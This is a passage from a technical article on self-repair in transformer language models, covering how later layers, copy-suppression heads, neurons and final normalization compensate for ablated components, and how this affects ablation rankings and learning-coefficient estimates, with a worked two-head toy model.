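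A straight line across prompts does not show that compensation is gradual on any single prompt. Suppose a later layer did nothing until the signal vanished, and then supplied 70% of what was missing. Its response would also be larger on prompts where the ablated layer had contributed more, and the regression would look the same. Ruling this out requires weakening the signal gradually on one prompt, as Ahmad and colleagues did in other models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying one layer's output by factors between 0 and 2. The larger the factor, the more strongly the next layer's output pointed against that layer's output, and this relationship was also close to linear.

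### Taking over and erasing less

The two toy rules from the first section correspond to the two responses in Chinchilla. The table shows what the later component, $f$, contributes before and after the experimenter changes $x$ from $u$ to zero:

| Rule for the later component | Its contribution before | Its contribution after | Change | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over: $f = 0$ if $x = u$, otherwise $f = u$ | $0$ | $u$ | $+u$ | $u$ and $u$ |
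| Erasing: $f = -x$ | $-u$ | $0$ | $+u$ | $0$ and $0$ |

The change is $+u$ in both rows, so the compensatory effect alone doesn't show whether a later layer takes over or erases less. The two cases differ in what that layer was doing in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues therefore looked at attention layers and MLPs separately. Changes in attention made up considerably more of the response after ablations early in the model. By layer 22 the MLPs were the better predictor, and at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of the response. The 92% figure that they attribute to the hydra effect thus mostly reflects MLPs erasing less. Part of the shift may be due to position, since layer 20, which took over in the published examples, cannot respond to the loss of a later layer.

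Whether ablation gives a misleading result depends on which of the two responses occurs. When a later attention layer takes over, ablation understates the importance of the removed layer, which produced the answer in the intact model. When MLPs erase less, the small drop more accurately reflects the layer's contribution. If an attention layer adds 2.0 to a logit and the MLPs respond by subtracting 1.4, the layer's net contribution is 0.6, which is what ablation measures. Reading the layer's output by itself gives 2.0, which is misleading. McGrath and colleagues also warn that interpreting a layer through its direct effect ignores the MLPs that will undo part of it.

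By this reasoning, ablation probably gives a fair estimate of how much the answer depends on layer 23. It is more likely to underestimate the contribution of earlier layers, where attention provides more of the compensation.

However, sorting the response into attention and MLPs separates the two behaviours only roughly. Some attention heads also push against the answer, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do, and this sorting would count them as taking over when they merely push less. One unit can also do both. Ahmad and colleagues followed a neuron in Gemma 2 9B that lowered the correct verdict's margin by 2.1 in the intact model. As they weakened and then reversed the signal it opposed, the neuron's contribution rose through zero to +3.9.

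The toy rules can be made more similar in the same way. The rule $f = u - x$ takes over without a switch, because it adds nothing when $x = u$ and adds $u$ when $x = 0$. It is the erasing rule plus the constant $u$, so the two have the same slope. A layer could therefore take over a job with the same kind of proportional response that MLPs use to erase, provided it also had its own access to the answer.

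### Ranking layers by ablation

McGrath and colleagues wanted to automate ablation studies with a program that removes components one by one and maps the network's structure from the results. The hydra effect complicates this because ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer. They add that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation.

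Self-repair changes how ablation ranks layers because the amount of repair varies from layer to layer. A layer that contributes 2.0 but has 70% of its loss repaired appears to contribute only 0.6, so it ranks below a layer that contributes 1.0 and has no repair. If every layer's loss were 70% repaired, the measured effects would be smaller but their order would stay the same. McGrath and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that compensation is rarely complete, since an automated search can then still detect an effect. They don't settle whether the ablated layer or its replacement should count as responsible for an answer, but suggest that philosophical theories of actual causation might help.

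Compensation of this size could also make a learning coefficient harder to estimate. Near a minimum, the average loss typically rises with the square of the change in the logits. If later layers cancel 70% of the logit change caused by a small nudge to a layer's weights, the rise in loss would be $0.3^2$, or 9%, of what it would be without compensation. Nobody has measured this effect in Chinchilla, and the estimate assumes that small weight changes provoke the same proportional response as a full ablation.

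### Opposition to the answer in newer models

Late components that push against the model's own answer are common in recent models. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the last MLP narrowed the lead of the tool the model was about to name in 27 of 32 runs on Gemma 3 4B and in 30 of 32 on Qwen 3 4B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B counting the characters in a word. On average, the second-to-last MLP suppressed about 4% of probability mass, the attention heads in the last layer a further 9%, and the last MLP 8%. This suppression could override a correct count the model had already computed.

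Both results come from intact models. They show opposition like that of Chinchilla's late MLPs, but not that it weakens after an ablation.

Patrawala and colleagues found a broader pattern when they compared the outputs of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. MLPs appeared to do most of the cancelling, while attention layers tended to reinforce one another. When they hid all of a layer's output from the next layer, the next layer sometimes began to write in the missing direction, which resembles self-repair.

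This cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes along the directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change, and +0.5, which strengthens it. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and the next, which has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. The pattern differs from erasure in Chinchilla because it is most pronounced in the first two-thirds of the layers and concerns everything a layer writes, whereas McGrath and colleagues measured only the top token's logit.

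Some of the opposition may be unrelated to the particular answer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the positive and negative contributions to the predicted token in 18 models and found that the negative ones totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. Oskin attributes them mainly to routine maintenance of the residual stream, since about three-quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of its input, whatever the model is about to predict.

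If such a function partly reverses whatever it receives, it will reverse less when an attention layer is missing. Part of what looks like repair in Chinchilla could therefore be general damping. The regression at layer 23 cannot rule this out, because damping would also grow in proportion to the layer's contribution.

### Why a model would compensate

Chinchilla 7B compensates for ablations even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues go further and say that they disprove the Redwood team's hypothesis. But dropout could still have produced or strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small, because a model trained with dropout achieves a lower training loss if it can manage without any one unit.

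The evidence on that narrower point is weak. In the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, participants expected backup heads to come from dropout, so they were surprised to hear of some in GPT-Neo, which they recalled was trained without it. The model is about the same size as GPT-2 small. One participant tested four heads in layer 6 on repeated random tokens. Ablating head 6.0, 6.6 or 6.11 alone lowered the loss, but once head 6.1 was ablated, removing the other three raised it. The participant had the impression that models trained without dropout still compensate, but less. Since all four heads are in the same layer, they cannot have responded to one another, so any response must have come from how later layers used their outputs.

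*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover head 9.9 grew steadily as GPT-2 small was trained further on IOI sentences, until it shifted abruptly. The paper lists dropout as a possible contributor but includes no comparison without dropout.

By contrast, Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers did not cancel each other in only two model families, GPT-2 and Phi, and they tentatively connect this with the dropout in those architectures. GPT-2 small nevertheless repairs itself well on IOI sentences. Of the ten heads in its IOI circuit that Ahmad and colleagues could test for a proportional response, seven showed one, and all seven were counterweights. A model can evidently compensate for missing heads without widespread cancellation between neighbouring layers.

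McGrath and colleagues conjecture that robustness to ablation might be useful during training, if gradient descent occasionally breaks a component while adjusting the weights. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that the idea needs further research. When the model is in use, the robustness seems to waste parameters, because no layer ever goes missing.

The later work on counterweights partly resolves the puzzle. If the opposition is already active in the intact model and is useful there, for example for removing wrong candidates or preventing overconfidence, then robustness to ablation is a side effect that training need not have rewarded directly. Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation of this type, in which successive layers refine the same prediction and so correct errors left by an ablation. These accounts fit erasure better than they fit layer 20, which increased its own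 support for the answer.

Training checkpoints can help test the alternatives. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent cancellation between neighbouring layers after 5% of training. It had begun to appear by 21% and grew stronger after that. If self-repair is a side effect of this cancellation, ablating layers at the same checkpoints should show the two developing together. If self-repair comes from natural dropout instead, a training run that often damages its own components should end with more of it than a smooth run.

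## What repairs an ablated head on ordinary text

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were observed on one sentence pattern, and the Chinchilla experiments removed whole layers on short factual prompts. Researchers more commonly ablate a single head on ordinary text, which neither result covers. Rushing and Nanda studied that case in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They found several processes that restore part of the lost output, one of which involves no attention head or MLP.

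### One head at a time on the Pile

Rushing and Nanda used text from the Pile, a large mixed collection that Pythia was also trained on. For up to a million tokens, they measured each head's direct effect on the logit of the token that actually came next. They then applied resample ablation to the head and measured how much that logit changed.

In Pythia-1B, ablating many of the heads lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, even when averaged over all the text. But most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so this average mostly reflects text on which the head does little. Rushing and Nanda therefore repeated the measurement on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of the models still showed self-repair, by widely varying amounts.

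The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still lowered the correct token's logit. It also varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed clear repair on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution. When the repair exceeded that contribution, removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Head 20.14 in the same model had large direct effects on some tokens, but its direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablating it.

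Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned that self-repair will undermine localization, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Even a large fractional reduction in those heads' measured effects would seldom change which ones a researcher picks out. This argument holds for prominent heads that are only partly repaired, but not for borderline heads or for a head like 20.14, whose ablation score gives little indication of what it contributes on a given token.

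### Separating the sources of repair

To find out what supplies the repair, Rushing and Nanda split it into three parts:

$$\text{self-repair} = C_{\text{heads}} + C_{\text{MLPs}} + C_{\text{norm}}$$

$C_{\text{heads}}$ is the total change in the direct effects of all attention heads after the ablated one, and $C_{\text{MLPs}}$ is the same total for the later MLPs. $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the remaining self-repair and measures the effect of the final rescaling (normalization).

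Many researchers treat this rescaling as a technicality, and Rushing and Nanda had expected heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of the repair.

### How the final rescaling hides a loss

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Suppose the stream has length 100 and one head contributes a vector of length 5, of which 2 units point in the same direction as the stream. Removing the head shortens the stream to about 98. The model now divides by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions grow by about 2%.

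If the correct token had a logit of 12 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, the other components supplied 11.5. After the ablation, the rescaling turns 11.5 into 11.73. The logit falls by only 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the measured self-repair is 0.23, almost half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

For a head with nothing after it except the normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive the general rule

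$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $S$ is the scaling factor in the intact model, $S'$ is the factor after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. The first term is the growth of the existing logit and the second is the loss of the head's share. Repair occurs when $S$ is larger than $S'$. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is the usual case because components that support the same token tend to write in similar directions, while a head's output on unrelated text rarely lines up with the stream.

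Their measurements agree. They looked at the 2% of tokens where head 11.2 in Pythia-160M has the largest direct effects. Ablating the head shrank the residual stream on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Choosing these tokens probably strengthens the effect, since the head's output agrees most with the rest of the model's output there.

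Head 11.10 in Pythia-160M is in the last layer, and Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel on the same input. (GPT-2 small also has a head 11.10, the unrelated negative name mover.) No later component can respond to the loss of this head, so any repair must come from the normalization. Rushing and Nanda still found repair there. With zero ablation, the correct logit sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting the correct token. In the example above, this would happen if the remaining logit grew by 5%, from 11.5 to 12.08.

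Across many layers and models, normalization restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, but this estimate is very uncertain. The direct effect is often close to zero, which makes the ratio of repair to direct effect extreme, so Rushing and Nanda counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. As a result, even values scattered evenly around zero would have a positive average. They concede that the figure could partly mean that normalization repair exceeds the whole direct effect in 30% of cases, and they recommend using it only as a sign that the mechanism exists. In one place they also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

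Another reason not to treat the 30% as recovered performance is that rescaling can also raise the logits of rival tokens. Suppose a rival token in the example had a logit of 10, to which the head contributed nothing, so the correct token led by 2 in the intact model. After the ablation, rescaling raises the rival to 10.2 and the correct token to 11.73, a lead of 1.53, compared with 1.5 without rescaling. Normalization restores 46% of the lost logit but only 6% of the lost lead, and the lead determines how probable the correct token is relative to its rival.

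Normalization does have a smaller effect when researchers measure the right answer's lead over a wrong one. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the indirect object task to study retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. In six Pythia models, ablating these heads removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong one. Normalization restored between 1% and 15% of that loss. These experiments also differ from those on the Pile in their task and the number of heads ablated, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

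Researchers can avoid most of this distortion by holding the scaling factor at its original value during the ablation, or by measuring the difference between two logits. Developmental measures may be less affected, because a small random change to a head's weights mostly moves its output in directions unrelated to the rest of the stream, which barely alters the stream's length. None of these studies tested this.

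### Neurons that subtract less

MLPs can restore a lost logit by erasing less, as they did in Chinchilla. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible. They could calculate each neuron's direct effect before and after an ablation because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs.

They first ablated Pythia-160M's head 10.11, which sits one layer before the final MLP, and examined the tokens on which that MLP supplied the most repair. On each token, they picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and it lowered the logit by less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole was nearly always raising the correct logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neurons that were lowering it.

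In four models, a few neurons accounted for a large part of the repair on any one token. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of tokens. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, most of the top neurons had been opposing the correct token before the ablation, but in Llama-7B this was typical only of the top one.

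Some of this concentration comes from the method, because when thousands of neurons' contributions shift up and down, the largest upward shifts will always stand out. Rushing and Nanda note that the top neurons' shifts can add up to more than the total repair, because other neurons shift in the opposite direction. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly respond, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel.

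The neurons involved also change from one prompt to the next. For head 10.11, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A researcher could ablate a head together with a known backup head, but joint ablation is hard to use here because no fixed set of neurons compensates for head 10.11 on all text.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood opposing component is attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. It is a negative name mover on the indirect object task, where it lowers the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the head does on ordinary text.

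Their opening example is "All's fair in love and war". After "and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more probable. In general, when earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit.

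McDougall and colleagues found both steps in the head's weights. They fed the head's attention mechanism a signal for one predicted token and measured how strongly it matched each token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. They then calculated how the head's output changes the logits when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

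To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they deleted everything else the head does and ran the model on a replica of GPT-2's training text. The stripped-down head kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output probabilities. When they instead scored the size of the change in loss on each token, copy suppression explained only 45%.

The head lowers the model's average loss on ordinary text, although it hurts almost as many individual predictions as it helps. About half of its benefit comes from the 5% of predictions it affects most. It also makes the model less confident, and removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Its opposition on the indirect object task is therefore a side effect of behavior that is useful elsewhere.

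Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head depends on the prediction it suppresses. If an experimenter ablates the heads that predict "Mary", head 10.7 attends much less to "Mary" and stops lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing only the input that the two negative name movers receive from the name movers, using the corresponding activations from a sentence with unrelated names. Both negative name movers then attended almost equally to the right and wrong names, with an average difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

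The explanation is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and the rest. They found that the rest affected head 10.7's attention slightly more, so the head does not seem to respond only to the prediction, and they do not know what the rest represents.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, so when the name movers are removed, they attend to it more and raise its logit. Rushing and Nanda describe a similar response in head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium, which contributes less when they add its own output to its input. The reduction is proportional to the amount added, as if the output also signalled that the job was done. They cite this as evidence that successive layers work on the same prediction, but they also note that induction heads and previous-token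 heads do not seem to be repaired.

As in Chinchilla, only one of the two responses makes ablation misleading. Ablation understates the name movers' contribution when a backup head starts copying, but not when head 10.7 stops suppressing.

### How much of the repair copy suppression supplies

McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small to copy suppression. That figure covers heads 10.7 and 11.10 together, so it is not an estimate for head 10.7 alone or for ordinary text. They ablated the name movers, added up how much each later head's direct contribution rose, and divided the two negative heads' share by the total. The total appears to include only attention heads, which would leave out repair by MLPs and normalization.

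Gupta and colleagues made a fuller accounting on the same task in larger models. They write the loss that reaches the output as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution removed with the retrieval heads, $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Copy suppression supplied 0.32 of it, or a third, and the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51.

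In Pythia, the share changes so much with the size of the model that no single percentage describes it. The table gives average values in logits, for ablations that remove a similar contribution from each model:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Less copy suppression | Other heads and MLPs | Normalization | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
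| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Copy suppression accounts for two thirds of the repair in the smallest model, essentially none in the next two, and between 28% and 41% in the three largest. Part of this variation may come from how Gupta and colleagues identified the suppressing heads. They took the two highest-scoring heads in each model, so repair by any further suppressing heads would be attributed to the other heads.

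The three smallest models repair the whole loss, and the right name's lead even grows slightly. The 12B model repairs about a third. Gupta and colleagues connect this difference partly with the amount of suppression before ablation. Copy suppression reduces the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and by 0.2 in the intact 12B model, so the larger model has much less suppression to relax.

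But a small net response can hide larger individual ones. In the 12B model, the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups restored only 0.07 logits in total. When Gupta and colleagues froze the 34 most helpful of these heads at their original outputs, the loss grew by 0.30 logits. The responses of different heads may partly cancel, and freezing a head also changes what later components do. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention, so the right joint ablation would be far easier to find there than in the 12B model.

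### Does ablation create the repair it measures?

An ablated model contains combinations of activations that may never occur on real text, and training did not prepare it to handle them sensibly. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting consequence of pushing the model outside its normal operation. They at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds because normalization repair follows from the arithmetic of rescaling and the way ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream. Other cases of repair might have similarly uninteresting explanations that nobody has found yet.

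They do not extend this to all self-repair, because normalization accounts for only part of it. They advise keeping interventions close to normal activations, for instance by avoiding zero ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues followed a stricter version of that advice. Their main analysis kept a neuron's activation between its values on a true statement and on a matching false one, although they also tried larger changes. Later units still responded in proportion to the change, so compensation does not require a large jump to an unnatural value. They also tested whether rescaling could explain the response, using one strongly responding neuron in each of three models. Rescaling could account for at most 0.6% of the change in the neuron's effect within the natural range, and at most 4.5% with changes several times larger. Each of these neurons switched from opposing the correct verdict to supporting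 it, which rescaling cannot cause because multiplying an effect by a positive number does not reverse its sign.

This is a good reply to the claim that self-repair is entirely an artefact, but the combination of activations may still be unusual, because the inserted value, though natural for that neuron, comes from a different statement than the activations around it. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that their swaps replace one signal with another and need not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a component often does. Their low figures for rescaling therefore do not apply to ordinary head ablations like those on the Pile.

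Copy suppression gives another answer to the objection. Researchers can see its effects on ordinary text without ablating the heads it responds to, and can read its mechanism from the weights, so the dependence between the heads exists before ablation reveals it.

For ranking heads, the size of the repair matters more than its origin, because repair caused by an unnatural intervention can hide a head's contribution as much as repair by a useful mechanism. The origin matters more when a researcher also claims that the intact model has spare heads.

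### Layers that partly reverse each other

If later components already oppose earlier ones on ordinary text, some repair should follow whenever an earlier component is missing. Patrawala and colleagues found such opposition in five of seven model families, as cancellation between neighbouring layers. It occurred during forward passes with no ablation, so it cannot be a reaction to abnormal activations.

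Several checks by Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the cancellation is part of how the models process text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it occurs more often on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, than on ordinary English words. It also becomes more frequent later in a document, by roughly one more pair of layers per thousand tokens. The cancellation also occurs in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which apply normalization differently from the other models. This is evidence against normalization being the cause. In most of the models, layers receive a rescaled input that hides the length of the residual stream, so a layer might write too much and the next layer might remove the excess.

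This makes repair through reduced opposition more plausible in those five families, but the study doesn't measure such repair. Patrawala and colleagues compared the directions in which whole layers write. They did not ablate single heads or record how much of the correct token's logit survived. Their closest test hid one layer's output from the next, which sometimes made the next layer write in the missing direction. They caution that hiding the output puts the model into a state it never encounters in normal use, and that the response may come from self-repair unrelated to the cancellation.

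Layer cancellation and head-level repair also occur in different parts of a model. Cancellation between neighbouring layers is strongest in the first two thirds, while Rushing and Nanda found head-level repair mainly in later layers, where heads have larger direct effects. GPT-2 is the clearest case against equating the two, since its heads self-repair on the Pile even though its neighbouring layers do not systematically cancel each other. Copy suppression, sparse neurons and normalization can all produce repair without such cancellation. In the five model families that do show cancellation, one could test for a connection by ablating single heads and checking whether repair is most complete for the heads whose output the next layer reverses most.

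## A two-head model in which the right answer is known

Researchers infer what each head contributes in GPT-2, Pythia and Chinchilla from the same kinds of measurement whose reliability is in question. A model small enough to solve by hand avoids this problem because its equations determine each head's contribution. The two-head model below is an original illustration, and its figures come from arithmetic, not from a trained network.

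Heads A and B must together pass on a signal at its original strength. Let $g$ be the gain, the factor by which they actually multiply the signal. The loss is

$$K = (g-1)^2$$

which is zero when $g = 1$ and rises to 1 when the heads pass on nothing. A has one weight, $a$, and B has one weight, $b$. The five arrangements differ in how $g$ depends on these weights. The intact model always has zero loss, and ablating a head means setting its weight to zero, so the cost of an ablation is simply the loss that follows it.

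With the other head's weight fixed, a head's learning coefficient here is 1/2 if the loss rises as the square of a small change to its weight, and 0 if the loss does not rise. If A alone determined $g$, with $g = a$ and $a = 1$, ablating A would raise the loss by 1 and its coefficient would be 1/2.

### How an estimate differs from the exact coefficient

An estimate of the coefficient depends on how steeply the loss rises, though the exact coefficient does not. Ji and colleagues give a formula for the estimate when the loss is exactly quadratic.

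Let $m$ be the curvature (the second derivative of the loss), so that a small change $u$ to the weight raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}mu^2$. The experimenter draws values of $u$ at random, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\tau m u^2 - \frac{u^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ sets how strongly the draws favour low loss, and $\rho$ sets how far they may stray from the trained weight. The draws have variance $\rho^2/(1+\tau\rho^2 m)$. Averaging the rise in loss over them and multiplying by $\tau$, as the estimator requires, gives

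$$q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{sm}{1+sm}, \qquad s = \tau\rho^2$$

For a head that does the job alone, $m = 2$. With $s = 10$, the estimate is 0.476, close to the exact value of 1/2.

The number $s$ sets the resolution of the estimate. A direction with curvature $1/s$ contributes half of its full value, and much flatter directions contribute almost nothing. When $s$ is small, $q$ is roughly $sm/2$ and measures steepness. When $s$ is large, every direction with any curvature contributes nearly 1/2, so $q$ effectively counts those directions. No setting of $s$ is obviously right for a real head. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found no gap between steep and flat directions, so the count kept growing as they raised $s$.

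The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum. If training stopped with A's weight 0.22 away from its best value, many of the random changes would improve the model. With $\tau = 10$ and $\rho = 1$, the estimate would then be slightly below zero, even though A alone produces the output. Wang and colleagues concede that they cannot verify this assumption and that it is unlikely to hold partway through training. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far the altered model's predictions move from those of the checkpoint itself, which makes the unaltered checkpoint a minimum by construction.

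### Two heads that share the work

In the first arrangement, called parallel redundancy, the heads' contributions add, so $g = a + b$, with $a = b = 0.5$. Ablating either head leaves a gain of 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.25. Ablating both raises it by 1, twice the sum of the increases from the single ablations.

For small changes $u$ and $v$ to the two weights, the loss is $(u+v)^2$, so the coefficient is 1/2 for each head alone and also 1/2 for the pair.

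Compare two heads with separate jobs, each of which must produce 0.5 on an output of its own:

$$K = (a-0.5)^2 + (b-0.5)^2$$

Ablating either head alone again raises the loss by 0.25, and each head again has a coefficient of 1/2, so only measurements on the pair distinguish separate jobs from a shared one. When the jobs are separate, ablating both heads raises the loss by 0.5, and the pair's coefficient is 1. When the heads share one job, ablating both raises the loss by 1, and the pair's coefficient is 1/2. Redundancy therefore makes the joint ablation effect larger than the sum of the single-head effects, and the joint coefficient smaller than the sum of the single-head coefficients.

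At finite resolution, each sharing head has an estimate of 0.476 and the pair has 0.488. Ji and colleagues prove that, for a quadratic loss, a group's estimate cannot exceed the sum of its members' estimates. In this model the pair's estimate is almost half below that sum, but for a group of redundant heads in Pythia-1B the shortfall was only 5.8%.

If ten heads contribute equally to the task, ablating one raises the loss by 0.01, while ablating all ten still raises it by 1. Each head's curvature is still 2 and its estimate 0.476. This is the clearest case for the claim that developmental measures detect structure that ablation misses. A threshold on single ablations could discard all ten heads, although together they perform the whole task.

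However, the advantage depends on the units. The calculation moves every weight by the same absolute amount, as the estimator of Wang and colleagues does. Ji and colleagues scale each change by the typical size of the weights it alters. Each of the ten weights is only 0.1, so the curvature in relative units is 0.02 and the estimate falls to 0.083. The exact coefficient is still 1/2. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) explains that the coefficient does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the weights, provided that one set of coordinates is a smooth function of the other.

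### A backup that switches on

In the second arrangement $a = b = 1$, and B acts only if A fails. The gain is $a$ when $a$ is at least 0.5 and $b$ otherwise. Ablating A activates B, which restores the full gain. Ablating B also leaves the gain unchanged, because B was contributing nothing. Ablating both reduces the gain by 1.

A small change to $a$ does not trigger the switch. The loss near the trained weights is $(a-1)^2$, as if A worked alone, so A has a coefficient of 1/2 and an estimate of 0.476. The developmental measure identifies the working head, which a single ablation would miss.

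The developmental measure also gives B a coefficient of 0, since the gain does not depend on $b$ while A is intact. Measuring the pair does not help detect B, because the pair's coefficient of 1/2 comes entirely from A. The measure detects B if the experimenter ablates A first. The loss is then $(b-1)^2$, and B's coefficient rises to 1/2.

Training on this data alone would not keep $b$ at 1, because the loss is the same for every value of $b$. A real backup head must get its weights from training on other inputs, or from something like dropout.

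### Repair in proportion to the loss

A switch is probably the wrong picture for most real compensation, which tends to grow steadily with the size of the loss. The third arrangement has

$$g = a + 0.7\,b\,(1-a)$$

with $a = b = 1$. B makes up 70% of whatever A fails to supply, about the share that later layers restored in the middle of Chinchilla 7B. Ablating A leaves a gain of 0.7 and costs 0.09, where it would cost 1 without B. Ablating B costs nothing, and ablating both costs 1.

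With B in place, $g = 0.7 + 0.3a$, so the loss is $0.09(a-1)^2$. A's curvature falls from 2 to 0.18, which is 9% of its value without B, and the damage from ablating A falls by the same proportion. A's exact coefficient is still 1/2, but the estimate at $s = 10$ falls by about a third, from 0.476 to 0.321. Proportional repair therefore lowers the estimated coefficient too, although by less than it lowers the ablation damage. Raising $s$ to 100 would bring the estimate back to 0.474.

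B again has a coefficient of 0. The intact model has no shortfall for B to repair, so the value of $b$ makes no difference.

If B repaired the whole loss instead of 70%, the gain would be $a + b - ab$, an example that Ji and colleagues also analyse. Removing either head alone would then have no effect, but removing both would do damage. Each head has a coefficient of 0, because changing its weight makes no difference while the other is fixed at full strength. When both weights change by small amounts $u$ and $v$, the loss is $u^2v^2$, which gives the pair a coefficient of 1/2. Single ablations and single-head coefficients therefore both miss complete redundancy.

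B could also have been erasing part of A's output all along, as the late MLPs in Chinchilla do. Suppose A writes 10/3 and B removes 70% of it, so that $g = a(1-0.7b)$ with $a = 10/3$ and $b = 1$. Ablating A now raises the loss by the full 1, even though B stops subtracting, which makes up for 70% of A's direct contribution. B is no longer invisible, because ablating it makes the gain too high and raises the loss by 5.4. B's coefficient is 1/2.

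### A head that few inputs need

The fourth arrangement has no compensation at all. A handles 99% of the inputs and B handles the remaining 1%, and each must produce a gain of 1 on its own inputs. Averaged over the data, the loss is

$$K = 0.99(a-1)^2 + 0.01(b-1)^2$$

B is indispensable on the inputs it handles, but ablating it raises the loss by only 0.01, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. Its exact coefficient is 1/2, the same as A's. Because its curvature is only 0.02, however, the estimate at $s = 10$ is 0.083. Raising the estimate to 0.476 would require $s = 1{,}000$.

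Both measures improve with better-chosen data. On B's own inputs, ablating B raises the loss by 1 and the estimate is 0.476. An even mixture of A's and B's inputs would give B an estimate of 0.455. The exact coefficient would be 1/2 in all these cases. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that two bodies of text give the same exact coefficient if they contain the same inputs and each input's frequency differs between them by at most some fixed factor. When a head's estimate differs between two such bodies of text, the difference comes from the finite resolution and reflects how much the head matters on each.

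B's exact coefficient drops abruptly from 1/2 if it handles one input in a million to 0 if it handles none. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, point out the same discontinuity in statistical models generally. They advise against calculating the coefficient from an estimate of the data distribution, since a tiny error in the estimate can change the answer completely. The finite-resolution estimate changes smoothly, so it is more useful than the exact value for ranking heads.

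### A switched-off head

The fifth arrangement contains an idle head. A does the whole job, with $a = 1$. B has two weights, $v$ for reading its input and $o$ for writing its output, and both are zero:

$$g = a + v\,o$$

Ablating B costs nothing, and ablating it along with A costs 1, exactly as much as ablating A alone.

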